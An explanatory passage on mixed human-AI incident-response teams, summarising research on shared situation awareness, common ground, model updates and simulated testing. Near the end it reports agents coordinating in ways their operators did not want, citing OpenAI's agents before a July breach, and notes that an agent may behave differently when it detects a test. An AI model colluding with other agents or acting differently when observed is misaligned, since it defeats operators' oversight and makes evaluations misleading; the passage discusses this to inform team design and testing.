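A team that responds to an AI incident may include AI agents, for example to search logs. Early evidence on mixed teams comes from the same kind of simulated drone crew that researchers used to study disruptions. *Team situation awareness within the context of human-autonomy teaming* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2017) compared all-human crews with crews whose pilot was a computer program. The mixed crews volunteered less information and asked for less. Crews that volunteered more information performed better, as in the Navy's experiments and among the Norwegian trauma teams.

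That program was much more limited than today's language models, which can explain a plan fluently even when they have misunderstood it. A human leader might take a fluent answer as a sign that the agent understands the situation, and not check. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, cite a 2024 study by Shaikh and colleagues in which language models did less than people to establish common ground, for instance by asking for clarification or acknowledging what someone had said. In the resuscitation study, stronger teams kept acknowledging each other when their coordination became disorderly.

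Giving everyone the same documents doesn't solve this. Lindley and colleagues argue that an outdated plan can stay in a shared folder, and an agent may keep following it because the text hasn't changed. They cite a 2026 finding that files meant to give agents context raised costs without generally improving their success. Their proposals for keeping people and agents aligned are based on two qualitative studies of teams and experience with their own software, and nobody has yet tested the proposals in an experiment.

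Familiarity with an AI agent can also become outdated faster than familiarity with a surgeon, whose habits change slowly, because a developer can replace the model behind the agent overnight. Bansal and colleagues (2019) found that an update can make an AI system more accurate and still make the people who use it perform worse, because it introduces errors that they haven't learned to expect. An organisation that updates an agent should probably treat it as a new team member and repeat some of the practice.

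Several agents may be copies of one model, so when they agree about the cause of an incident, they may all be making the same mistake. Agents that predict each other well can also be dangerous because they may coordinate in ways their operators don't want, as OpenAI's agents did before the July breach.

Agents are easier to study than fire crews in one respect. Researchers can reset an agent and repeat a simulated incident as often as they like, whereas a crew would remember the surprise. Comparing what the agent does with what its human colleagues predicted would directly measure how accurate their models of it are. The main weakness is that an agent may behave differently if something in the simulation reveals that it is a test.
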